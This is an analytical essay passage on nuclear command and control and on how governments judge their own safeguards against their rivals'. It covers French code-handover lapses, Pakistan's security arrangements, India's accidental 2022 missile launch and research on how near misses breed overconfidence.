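France claims that technical controls have solved the problem of unauthorized launch. In *France* (2019), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas compares this official account with the historical record. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Critics in the 1970s nicknamed this rule the "nuclear monarchy", and the government soon embraced the name. Former presidents and their military aides have said that the president holds half of the code and his private chief of staff the other half. Bruno Tertrais, an analyst who served on two commissions that wrote French defence white papers, maintains that no French weapon can detonate without a code. He adds that French submarine commanders, "unlike their US counterparts", have never been technically able to launch armed missiles on their own.

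Tertrais rates French controls above those of the United States, France's ally. He may be right, but Pelopidas lists the procedures on board French submarines among the things outsiders do not know, so nobody without a clearance can check the claim.

France also had to plan for the death of its leader. Authority passes to the prime minister and then to the defence minister, and the rest of the list is secret. In 1964 Georges Pompidou, then prime minister, told the National Assembly that a "qualified" person, who might be outside Paris, had to be able to order retaliation at once. Half a century later a television documentary brought the subject up again, and the president of the Senate said that he had not known of the arrangement and found it abnormal. Britain's letter on the submarine and France's list of successors both made retaliation more certain by adding to the people who might have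 to decide on it.

Several accounts describe lapses in the handover of France's nuclear codes between presidents. When Charles de Gaulle resigned in 1969, three days passed before the interim president, Alain Poher, tried to find out about the nuclear forces. His chief of staff did not have the information, and the defence minister supplied it in an envelope. Poher took over again when de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, died in office in 1974. He said that the medallion supposed to contain the codes was empty. One general recalled that the air force's nuclear units then received a message telling them to ignore any order from the presidency, because the president was dead and nobody knew where the code was. According to one story, it was in Pompidou's safe, but the combination had changed the week before and the secret service had to send a locksmith. In a well-known anecdote, François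 Mitterrand put whatever he received from his predecessor in 1981 into a jacket that then went to the dry cleaner's.

Some of these stories conflict, and some have probably been embellished. They describe failures of "always". A state whose code is locked in a dead man's safe cannot start a nuclear war by mistake, but it cannot retaliate either, and French deterrence supposedly rested on the certainty that the president could retaliate.

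A more dangerous failure apparently happened at the air base at Orange in 1966. A short circuit produced a false order for a wartime take-off, and a pilot took off carrying a nuclear weapon. The first requests for him to return did not follow the protocol, so he refused to answer them, and a rule meant to stop an enemy from faking a recall blocked a genuine one. He was waiting for confirmation of his attack order when he ran short of fuel and had to return. French accounts treat the episode as evidence that the system was robust, and in one respect it was, since the pilot did not attack without the second order. Robert Galan, a former pilot in the same force, thought the landing very dangerous because the early bombs were so sensitive.

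Admiral Philippon, de Gaulle's private chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that he had not reported the incident to the president, and supposed that de Gaulle would have judged it the most serious of all. The presidency based its claim to control on one man's knowledge and authority, but the officer closest to him had chosen not to tell him about the incident.

### What officials can afford to admit

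Pelopidas gives three reasons to treat official claims about command systems with caution. The first is that these claims describe how a system works but are also meant to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain and the public that accidents will not happen. An honest list of faults would defeat the second purpose. Harold Brown faced the same conflict in 1980, when he wanted the Pentagon to be candid in private and quiet in public.

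His other reasons concern the witnesses. People who know the system have a professional duty, and often feel a patriotic one, to hide its weaknesses. They are also few, so accounts that look independent may come from the same person, and this gets harder to notice as the years pass and more books appear. He thinks the problem is worst in France. He writes that French law has no equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act, and that a 2008 law lets the government keep documents on making nuclear weapons secret forever. Most of the specialists who write on the subject have worked for think tanks that depend on money from the state and the arms industry.

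A collision between two submarines shows how disclosure rules affect what the public learns. On the night of 3 February 2009, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both carrying ballistic missiles, collided under the Atlantic. Three days later the French authorities announced that their submarine had hit a submerged object, "probably a container". They may have believed this at first, since both crews were trying to be undetectable. But British law gave outsiders a way to ask about the collision, and after a Freedom of Information request the British government released an account saying that the two vessels had touched at very low speed and that nuclear safety was never in doubt. The French government also came to acknowledge that the object had been another submarine.

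In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers while a nuclear device was in Algeria for a test. According to older American accounts, the government exploded the device early to keep it from the rebels. Tertrais has since concluded that the rebels were never in a position to seize it, because it was not at the base they controlled and moving or detonating it would have been extremely hard. But he also found that only a platoon of gendarmes and a company of soldiers guarded the site. Pelopidas thinks the case deserves more archival research and leaves it open.

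### Luck in the Cuban crisis

In an earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) examined what states failed to learn from nuclear crises, above all the Cuban missile crisis. He used previously unused French documents to trace how France experienced the crisis and how its interpretation changed afterwards. He identified several sources of overconfidence in leaders' ability to control such crises. He argued that some of these took a "particularly acute form" in France, although they also exist in other nuclear states.

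He disputes the common argument that nuclear weapons keep crises under control by frightening leaders into being careful. He argues that the mere presence of the weapons does not guarantee fear, so it does not guarantee caution either. An account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by Chatham House, the London research institute, fits this view. It says Washington and Moscow reached the turning point only when each began to worry that it could not control escalation. If that is right, doubt about control did much to end the crisis, and leaders who remember it as a success of good management have learned the wrong lesson.

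Pelopidas also wants scholars to take luck seriously, meaning that some good outcomes depended on things nobody controlled. This affects how much comfort one can take from the past. Suppose that before 1962 a government thought it equally likely that crises are well controlled, with a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, or badly controlled, with a 20 percent chance. The crisis passes without a war. The probability that crises are well controlled should then rise to

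0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55 percent.

A single peaceful ending is very weak evidence of safety, and a government that takes it as proof has made a large mistake. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and colleagues, 2023) examined how the crisis might have gone differently and found that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume. But nobody can test a history that did not happen, so a defender of the official view can always say that some further safeguard would have held.

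Pelopidas chose France partly because he expected to find overconfidence there, whereas Sagan had chosen the United States as a country where safety problems ought to be rare. The French case therefore does not show how widespread overconfidence is among nuclear states, but it does show that overconfidence can develop in a state that took no direct part in the Cuban missile crisis and no part in the argument over NORAD's computers.

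### China

Siegfried Hecker, who once directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thinks Americans underestimate China's capacity to innovate. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he rejects the common American assumption that China built its arsenal by copying and stealing as politically convenient and mistaken. He points out that Soviet help stopped in the late 1950s. China then exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, largely by its own efforts.

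His subject is where the weapons came from, not whether the controls on them are good. The two questions are easy to confuse, because someone who believes that a rival copied a weapon may also doubt that the rival understands it well enough to keep it safe. China's record in physics is a reason to resist that inference, but it doesn't show how Chinese officers guard the warheads or who could launch them.

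Hecker is among the Americans most sympathetic to China's nuclear programme, but he still thinks the United States leads the world in nuclear security. He calls China a "responsible" nuclear state and says it has improved its protection of nuclear materials, but he gives much of the credit to cooperation with the United States. He took part in the exchanges he is defending, so he has a reason to think well of their results. He also mentions China's "troublesome" early dealings with Pakistan.

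Few foreigners have seen China's nuclear weapons programme firsthand. After the physicist Harold Agnew retired from Los Alamos, a physicist with links to the programme invited him to China. Agnew, who had watched an American bomb's arming wires come out at a NATO base in 1960, agreed on condition that he could see the Lop Nur test site, and became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, talked to the drillers and took pieces of rock back to Los Alamos for analysis, which could help American scientists interpret seismic signals from Chinese tests. This was remarkable openness between two weapons programmes, but the visit concerned testing and could reveal little about launch procedures.

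The number of known accidents is a poor guide to any of these arsenals. If a state has had *N* accidents and a fraction *d* of them has become public, outsiders know of

*K* = *N* × *d*.

If two states have each had 100 accidents, and 25 percent become public in the first but only 2 percent in the second, the public will know of 25 and 2, and the more secretive state will look more than ten times as safe. Estimating *N* from *K* requires *d*, which secrecy also hides. Britain's total rose because a newspaper kept asking for six years, which no Chinese newspaper could do about China's arsenal.

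Disclosure is incomplete even in the more open states. In 2014 the US Air Force reported that it had suspended 34 missile launch officers for cheating on proficiency tests. Chatham House connects such cases to harsh inspections and heavy punishment for mistakes, which can make staff afraid to report errors and lead commanders to cover them up. It concludes that the full extent of accidents in the nuclear states is unknown. This is truer of China than of the United States. Either an American official who distrusts China's controls or a Chinese official who trusts them may be right, but neither can point to a public record that would persuade the other.

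## How have outsiders, India and Pakistan judged the arsenals of South Asia?

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India then published its doctrine, the rules for when it would use the weapons, but said little about who controlled them. Pakistan kept its doctrine vague on purpose but described its command system at length. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who served in the organisation that runs Pakistan's nuclear controls, explains in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) that Pakistani officials thought a new nuclear power owed the world an account of its controls. Foreigners therefore know more about Pakistan's command system than about China's, yet they have worried far more about Pakistan's.

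### What outsiders feared

Some of the fear came from what Pakistani nuclear scientists had already done. A. Q. Khan, who ran the laboratory that enriched Pakistan's uranium, passed nuclear technology and materials to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2001 two retired scientists from the country's atomic energy commission reportedly met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan.

The rest came from the violence inside the country. In March 2009 David Kilcullen, an expert on counter-insurgency, warned that the Pakistani state might collapse within one to six months. Bruce Riedel, who helped lead the Obama administration's review of policy on the region, feared that Pakistan could become a jihadist state. The American political scientist Christopher Clary collected these warnings in *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (2010) and pointed out that Pakistan had neither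 collapsed nor become a jihadist state.

Clary also reviewed the attacks that commentators had linked to the arsenal. In November 2007 a suicide bomber hit a bus carrying staff to the Sargodha air base, and a month later another hit a school bus outside the base at Kamra. In August 2008 two bombers killed 70 people at the gates of the ordnance factories at Wah, where many analysts think Pakistan assembles its nuclear weapons. But the Pakistani Taliban claimed the Wah attack as a strike on a maker of conventional munitions. By Clary's count, militants had got past the perimeter in only one attack on a sensitive military site. The attacks showed that militants could reach garrison towns, which is worrying, but not that they could reach a warhead.

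### How the Strategic Plans Division answered

In February 2000 Pakistan set up a National Command Authority, a committee of political and military leaders, to control its nuclear weapons. The authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, plans the weapons' use, oversees their development and guards them. General Khalid Kidwai led the division from the start and stayed on after he retired from the army in 2007. By 2010 the division's security branch had 9,000 to 10,000 people.

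Pakistan's main safeguard in peacetime is to keep its weapons in pieces. In 2003 Pervez Musharraf, the president, said that Pakistan kept warheads and missiles in different places and that there was "no button in our case". Staff may also store the nuclear cores apart from their triggers, so that thieves would have to raid two buildings to get a complete bomb. Separate cores gave American weapons similar protection in the 1950s, until designers moved to sealed weapons. Clary thinks this makes an accidental launch or detonation in peacetime much less likely than it was in the Cold War. The conventional explosive could still go off in a fire or a road accident, though, and Pakistan has tested too few weapons to be sure that this would cause no nuclear yield.

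The division also changed its procedures after the A. Q. Khan affair. Khan had overseen his own laboratory's guards, and the most senior people in the nuclear organisations had been exempt from screening. The division took over the inner guard, extended screening to the most senior people, and began surprise inspections to compare the material a plant produced with what it used and wasted. The division did learn from the failure, though only after the smuggling had gone on for years.

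Investigators screen staff again every two years, looking at their friends, family and political views. As of 2002, only about five percent of lower-ranking military candidates apparently passed. That sounds strict, but a low pass rate means little by itself, because a test that rejected people at random could have one too. What matters is how much likelier a loyal candidate is to pass than a disloyal one. Let *q* be the share of candidates who would help militants, and suppose a loyal candidate is *k* times as likely to pass. If *q* is small, the share of disloyal people among those who pass is about

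*q* / *k*.

If *q* is one in 200 and *k* is 10, one in 2,000 people would be disloyal after screening. Kidwai put the nuclear workforce at about 70,000, of whom some 2,000 had critical knowledge. With these invented values of *q* and *k*, a fairly good screening programme would still leave about 35 disloyal people in the workforce, including about one with critical knowledge. The two-person rule exists because no screening is perfect. Pakistan sometimes requires three people, but officials have not explained when.

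Pakistani accounts of the locks on the weapons differ. A former nuclear scientist said in 2004 that every warhead had a code lock. Kidwai spoke in 2006 of a "functional equivalent" of permissive action links. Two other men from the division, one serving and one recently retired, wrote only that no single person could operate a weapon. Clary notes that this is a much lower standard than a lock that needs a code from the command authority. Khan, despite his years in the system, wrote in 2019 that the warheads "likely" contain codes. The simplest kind of lock, a padlock on a container, gives no protection once soldiers take the weapon out.

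Clary concluded that Pakistan's system was reasonably secure in peacetime and that outsiders had exaggerated the danger, though he still considered it unacceptably high. He thought insiders and attackers posed a greater risk there than in any other established nuclear state, and that nobody could know whether Pakistan's precautions were enough. An institute funded by India's defence ministry published the study, so the publisher's interests don't easily explain the study's fairly favourable verdict on Pakistan.

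### Weapons near the front

Most of this protection depends on the weapons staying in storage. After a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, India worked on plans, which became known as "Cold Start", for a quick, limited invasion in response to a terrorist attack. The invasion was meant to stop before Pakistan felt forced to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan responded in 2011 by introducing the Nasr, a ballistic missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres. Pakistani soldiers would have to move it close to the fighting to threaten an invading army.

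Pakistani officials maintain that the command authority would keep central control of every weapon even in war, and that field commanders have no part in the decision to fire. Khan is less sure. He writes that in a crisis leaders could send out assembled weapons with some authority delegated in advance, send out the parts and assemble them on the spot, or leave everything in storage. Storage is the safest option but weakens deterrence. Sending out parts keeps control tight, but the weapons might not be ready in time to respond to a surprise attack, so Khan thinks Pakistan would be very unlikely to rely on this option. He thinks a deployed force could tilt towards "partial pre-delegation", in which officers holding the weapons have standing instructions for what to do if communications fail. In an invasion, he writes, "always" would probably take priority over "never".

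Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission for the same reason, and British prime ministers leave letters for their submarine captains. But a missile crew a few kilometres from advancing tanks cannot wait the way a hidden submarine can, and it might lose touch with headquarters for ordinary reasons. This is the best-founded foreign fear, partly because a man who helped build the system shares much of it.

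In *Stability under Pressure*, published by the French institute Ifri, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar (2026) urges her government to answer crises with "doctrinal discipline" rather than louder nuclear signals. She also complains that Europeans read Pakistan's doctrine through "alarmist shortcuts", including worries about tactical weapons and command and control. She replies that the arsenal is defensive and aimed only at India. That may well be true, but a defensive weapon can still go off by accident or be fired without authorization.

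### Confidence in public

American leaders were much more reassuring in public than the analysts were. In 2009 Barack Obama said he was confident that Pakistan's arsenal was safe. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region, called the security of the sites "adequate". Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was "comfortable" that the weapons were secure and pleased with what American help had achieved. But in the same period an unnamed American official described steady efforts by extremists to place sleeper agents in the laboratories.

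These statements don't quite contradict one another. Mullen said that a terrorist seizure was not imminent, but he also called it a strategic concern that everyone shared. An official can think a disaster unlikely this year and still worry about it. Washington also needed the Pakistani army's cooperation against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, which was another reason to be polite. Clary complains that many of those who gave judgments had seen secret evidence, so the public heard their conclusions without the reasoning.

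Public doubt might also have made the weapons less safe. In May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, close to Pakistan's top military academy, and flew out apparently without any Pakistani response. Western commentators asked whether an army that had missed bin Laden could guard its warheads. Dalton and Perkovich (2011), at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reported in *Alliance is Unstable, Not Pakistan's Nukes* that people in Islamabad instead asked whether the Americans or the Indians could steal the weapons. A television host who shared this fear asked what guarantee there now was that the country's strategic assets were safe. Dalton and Perkovich called the fear unfounded because killing one man is far easier than capturing weapons from several guarded sites. They thought the weapons were probably quite secure from terrorists too, since the army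 prizes them above everything else.

The fear of an American raid still matters because the division relies first on secrecy to protect its weapons, moving them discreetly rather than in heavily guarded convoys that outsiders could spot. If Pakistani officers fear a raid, they have more reason to move weapons often and with little visible protection, which makes an ambush easier. An American president who thinks the arsenal is badly guarded therefore has a safety reason, as well as a diplomatic one, not to say so.

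At a Democratic fundraiser in California in October 2022, Joe Biden called Pakistan "maybe one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and said that it had nuclear weapons "without any cohesion". The White House published the text of his speech, according to DW's *Pakistan calls in US ambassador to explain Biden comments* (2022). Pakistan's government called the remark "factually incorrect and misleading" (Arab News, *After Biden's comment on nuclear program*, 2022) and summoned the American ambassador.

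SpaceWar's *US says 'confident' Pakistan can secure nukes after Biden uproar* (2022) reported that, four days after the speech, a State Department spokesman said the United States was confident that Pakistan could secure its nuclear assets. Biden had sounded much gloomier. But he never had to explain what he meant by cohesion, and he may have been thinking of the country's politics rather than its guards, so it would be a mistake to treat his offhand phrase as the secret American assessment.

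Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, Pakistan's foreign minister, answered that his country's weapons met every standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks whether nuclear programmes are peaceful. He suggested that Biden worry instead about India, which had mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan.

### The missile of March 2022

Seven months earlier, at about seven in the evening on 9 March 2022, an Indian missile crossed the border, flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace by the Pakistani military's measurement, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It had no warhead and hurt nobody. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day. India acknowledged the firing only on 11 March, in a three-paragraph statement that blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).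 Kimball (2022) reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that a Pakistani official identified the missile as a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, and called it nuclear-capable.

On 15 March Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, told Parliament that the missile system was "very reliable and safe" and that safety procedures were "of the highest order". Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022) reports that in the same speech he said an inquiry would establish the exact cause and the ministry was reviewing its procedures. He therefore vouched for the procedures before anyone knew whether they had failed. The Indian news site The Wire complained that he still would not name the missile, the launch site or the service involved.

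Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* lists the questions that Pakistan's foreign office had already published. The office asked what normally prevents an accidental launch, why the missile had not destroyed itself, and whether India kept missiles ready to fire even during maintenance. It also asked why India had said nothing until Pakistan did, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the weapon. Foreigners had been asking Pakistan that last question for twenty years. Moeed Yusuf, the national security adviser, asked the world to consider whether India could keep its weapons safe. He added that it was hard to believe anything the Indian government said, so it isn't clear that he would have accepted any answer.

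Most of the questions were still good ones, and a court case in India eventually produced part of an answer. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that it had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure and causing the launch (Janes, 2022). In five months the official explanation had changed from equipment failure to human error. One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In March 2024 the Air Force told the court that the missile's "combat connectors" had been left attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024), which drew on Indian press reports. People had skipped a routine step, as at Minot in 2007, and this missile, at least, had been able to fire when nobody meant to fire it.

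Sharma told the court that he could not have stopped the launch and that two other officers had overridden on-screen warnings about the danger of firing a live weapon. Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, uses his plea to argue that the problem went well beyond one person's mistake. Sharma wanted his job back and Kazmi was making her country's case, so both had an interest in what they argued. The Air Force's statement about the connectors deserves more weight, because the Air Force had good reason to wish it were not true.

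The Indian government also changed its tone in court. Its lawyer told the same court that the missile "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Independent's *India’s government says missile misfire in Pakistan could have led to war*. Singh had needed to make the system sound safe to Parliament, but the government now needed the officers' offence to sound grave. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the public heard the alarming one only because an officer sued.

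Pakistan rejected the inquiry's findings the day after the Air Force announced them. In *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022), its foreign ministry said that "systemic loopholes" could not be explained away as individual error, and again demanded a joint investigation. Sagan, who expects organisations to blame the operator, would probably agree that individual error was not a sufficient explanation. But the ministry then offered Pakistan's restraint as proof of "systemic maturity". That restraint has simpler explanations. Kimball points out that relations were fairly calm at the time and that the missile hit no military target and killed nobody. Pakistan's response that evening is weak evidence of how its officers would read a similar radar track in a crisis, and the ministry had warned that a misreading over such short distances could have "grave consequences".

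### The exchange of May 2025

The next crisis came three years later, on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and bombed targets there on 7 May, and the two countries fought until 10 May. Five days after the fighting stopped, Singh spoke to soldiers in Srinagar. He asked whether nuclear weapons were safe in the hands of "such an irresponsible and rogue nation" and called for the International Atomic Energy Agency to supervise them. Deccan Herald reported the speech in *In Srinagar, Rajnath Singh questions beggar Pakistan's ability to manage nuclear weapons*, and Eastern Eye carried Reuters' version in *India's defence minister says IAEA should monitor Pakistan’s nuclear weapons*.

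Singh's evidence was that Pakistan had repeatedly threatened India with its weapons. Those threats concern what Pakistan's leaders might deliberately order. He offered no evidence on whether a warhead could explode in a fire, or whether a thief or a disloyal officer could get hold of one.

Pakistan's foreign ministry replied the same day that Singh was ignorant of the agency's mandate (*Pakistan condemns the remarks of Indian Defence Minister*). The ministry had a point, because the agency inspects civilian programmes and does not guard nuclear weapons. But Bhutto Zardari had overlooked this in 2022, when he cited the agency's standards in defence of Pakistan's weapons.

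The ministry then said that the agency should worry about repeated thefts of nuclear and radioactive material in India. Dawn reported that the ministry listed three thefts of californium in 2021 and claimed that the cases pointed to a black market. Later, *Pakistan rejects India’s misrepresentation on nuclear issue*, from the state news agency APP, quoted a Pakistani spokesman on californium worth over 100 million dollars that someone had offered for sale in India. Californium is an intensely radioactive metal that industry uses as a source of neutrons. It is not a bomb material, and reactors make far less than a gram of it a year, so reports of that much californium are weak evidence until a laboratory confirms them. Even if every case were genuine, the thefts would be better evidence of how India guards radioactive sources than of how it guards warheads.

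After John Bolton, once Donald Trump's national security adviser, commented to an Indian outlet on Singh's speech, Pakistan's ministry said it was "fully confident" in its security and its command structures. It added in its *Statement by the Spokesperson in response to a media query* that the world should worry more about the people who control India's arsenal. Newspapers in both countries repeated these claims, often with more relish than the officials. The original statements are more useful because governments can be held to them, but those from 2025 contained hardly any information about how either country controls its weapons. Pakistan's questions about the missile in 2022 were much more specific, and India left most of them unanswered.

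### A new command and an old suspicion

In November 2025 Pakistan changed the top of its command system through the 27th amendment to its constitution. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who had overseen the Strategic Plans Division, and made the army chief the chief of defence forces as well. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

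A single line of command may reduce confusion in a crisis, but it also leaves fewer senior officers who could object to an order from the army chief. The change may be smaller than it looks, because army generals had held the old chairman's post for many years, and Khan wrote in 2019 that the military ran nuclear affairs on the prime minister's behalf.

Four months later the journalist Shivanand Kanavi published an interview with Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser and ambassador to Pakistan. Menon said Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme was the only one in the world under military control, and he called its insider threat "serious". He said that as people became radicalised, a brigadier or a pilot might take matters into his own hands.

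Earlier in the interview, Kanavi asked Menon whether India's nuclear submarines raised the same problem as Pakistan's short-range weapons, which critics say force Pakistan to hand control to junior officers. Menon agreed that submarines were harder to control than weapons on land, but said that other countries had solved the problem by technical means and that India would keep central control through "protocols and technical fixes". He said nobody could give a complete guarantee, but the precautions gave him "a very high level of assurance".

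Menon had good reason to worry about the short-range weapons. An officer with a nuclear artillery shell near a collapsing front has less time and less information than a submarine captain, and more reason to fire. Khan, writing from the Pakistani side, shares this worry. Menon was also right that soldiers dominate Pakistan's programme, although the prime minister formally chairs the command authority.

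Menon's confidence in the submarines is less well supported. Britain decided against coded locks for its submarines and relies on its officers. India promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it depends on retaliation. It faces the same choice as Britain, and Menon did not say what it had decided. He also gave Pakistan no credit for its screening or its codes, although Pakistan has published more about its arrangements than India has about its submarines.

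Menon described India's launch procedure as a rigorous process that would stop any madman from starting a nuclear war. In this part of the interview, neither man mentioned India's accidental missile launch in 2022. That missile was conventional, so the launch is not direct evidence about the submarines, but it shows that a missile can be launched by mistake, without a madman.

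## Why do governments judge their own controls more kindly than a rival's?

Menon trusted India's nuclear submarines more than Pakistan's short-range missiles, and officials in other countries have also judged their own weapons more favorably than a rival's. They may know more about their own weapons. They may also misread their own near misses, gain something by sounding sure, or hold a rival to a harsher standard without noticing. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If the cause is a lack of information, a state that learns more about its rival should worry less. If officials are claiming more confidence than they have, they should express more worry in private papers than in speeches.

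### What each side can see

A government can read the manuals for its own safeguards and question the people who run them. It learns about a rival's safeguards mostly when something goes wrong in public, such as a theft of uranium or a missile landing in the wrong country. In November 1979 Brezhnev knew from the press that American fighters had taken off, but he could not see the officers who had checked the sensors and found no sign of an attack.

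Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries protect their weapons in exactly the same way, with four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten. Officials who know about all four on their own side will put the chance that everything fails at

0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000.

If a government can confirm only one of its rival's safeguards, the lowest risk it can vouch for is one in ten. The rival's arsenal then looks a thousand times more dangerous than its own, even though the two are equally safe. A careful analyst would report that the rival's true risk could be anywhere between one in ten and one in ten thousand, but that range is not much use to a president who wants to know whether to worry.

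American doubts about Russian storage sites in the 2000s fit this explanation well. U.S. government staff could not visit some of the sites, and there had been a theft from Luch.

But a state also knows its own failures better than anyone else does. In 1967 the US military had a secret list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents, while the first public list, a year later, had 17. Better information should have made American officials more worried about their arsenal than foreigners were. It explains their kinder judgment only if leaders heard about the safeguards but not the failures. Filtered reporting inside the services kept some failures from them. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis also suggested that people can more easily keep an established belief when contrary evidence arrives bit by bit, because they can dismiss each piece as unimportant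 or treat it as an exception. A defense secretary who hears of one accident a year may never change his mind, though the same accidents in a single list might persuade him.

Foreigners know more about Pakistan's command system than about China's, yet they worry about Pakistan's far more. Militants in Pakistan and A. Q. Khan's smuggling justify some of that worry, so this is only a rough test of whether openness brings trust. Still, it counts against the idea that governments would judge their rivals' controls as kindly as their own if each side simply explained its system.

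### Near misses that pass for successes

Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon, of Georgetown University's business school, study how people interpret lucky escapes. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" narrowly, to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. In *Lessons learned in blood* (2023), Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow such escapes, and that organisations often fail to learn from them.

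In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both very differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, even if their estimate of the probability of failure had not changed. An official could therefore quote the same one-in-a-million figure before and after a near miss and still take more risk.

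The kindness to the lucky manager resembles outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8 percent of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate an average of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the doctor had made it, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient had. These differences are large, between about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations, even though the decisions were identical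 when they were made. Even participants who thought outcomes should not count were influenced by them, though that estimate is much less precise.

Expertise does not seem to help much. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked members of the public and risk analysts about insurance and evacuation. In both groups, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to leave when another hurricane threatened, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

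How should a near miss change an estimate of risk? Suppose officials have seen one serious accident in ten years, and the last safeguard has failed in one of ten tests. They put the yearly risk of disaster at

1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100.

In the eleventh year there is another accident, and the safeguard holds. Their new estimate should be

2/11 × 1/11 ≈ 1 in 60.

The risk now looks about two-thirds higher, because both the accident and the safeguard's success are new evidence. Someone who notices only that the safeguard held will think the risk has fallen. But if officials already knew exactly how often such accidents happen, only the safeguard's success would be new evidence, and they would be right to worry slightly less.

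How people judge a near miss depends heavily on how it is described. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People who hear the vulnerable version take more precautions. After Goldsboro, the Pentagon gave the public a resilient version, in which there was no explosion and no hazard. Parker Jones of Sandia wrote a vulnerable one, in which a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. Brown and Shulman divided in the same way over the false warning of November 1979. Hans Mark's claim after Damascus that the Titan was "perfectly safe" is another resilient reading, as is the Pakistani ministry's praise of its own "systemic maturity" in 2022.

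Yet participants in these experiments were lenient toward a manager they did not know, so we would expect governments to be as lenient about a rival's near misses as about their own. The theory can explain why they are not only if each side hears its own near misses described as proof that its safeguards work, and its rival's described as near disasters. That is plausible, since news of a rival's false alarm usually describes the scare but not the checks that ended it. The experiments did not test this explanation.

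Evidence from real storms is also weaker than evidence from questionnaires. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while the hurricane was approaching, and surveyed 255 of them again some months after it missed the state. They were less worried the second time, but anyone would worry less once a storm had gone, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not had a near miss. Dillon also cites an older study by Dow and Cutter of two 1996 hurricanes. The first spared South Carolina, and the needless evacuation had only a minor effect on whether people evacuated for the second.

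NASA's experience suggests that leaders can change how staff see near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen and his co-authors found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Chatham House recommends a "premortem" to nuclear officials, in which a group imagines that a weapon has gone off by accident and works backwards to the causes. The exercise makes people spell out how their controls could fail before an accident happens.

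### The reward for sounding sure

Claiming firm control helps a government deter rivals and helps it politically at home, whether or not it has that control, so foreigners learn almost nothing from the claim. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett writes that governments also have very strong incentives to hide close calls and everything connected with them, including how their warning and launch procedures work.

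Officials might then express more confidence in public than they feel. The best way to find out is to compare their public statements with what they wrote to each other at the time. In a secret memo from November 1979, Brown sounded reassured, but by June 1980 he was worried and still wanted as little publicity as possible. The first memo supports the explanation that officials misread near misses, while the second supports the explanation that they had incentives to sound confident.

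Soviet evidence suggests the same conclusion as the later memo. According to Podvig, the operators of the early-warning system trusted it less than the official line suggested.

However, a secret memo does not necessarily record what its writer believed, because officials also try to persuade each other. The officer who told Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental explosion "approaches zero" was briefing him while sealed weapons were entering the stockpile, and the services had an interest in the president's approval. Spending decisions can be better evidence of what officials believed, because they involve trade-offs. Before the November alarm, the Pentagon had refused to pay for a separate test computer for NORAD. Its officials probably thought the risk was small, or at least less pressing than other claims on the budget.

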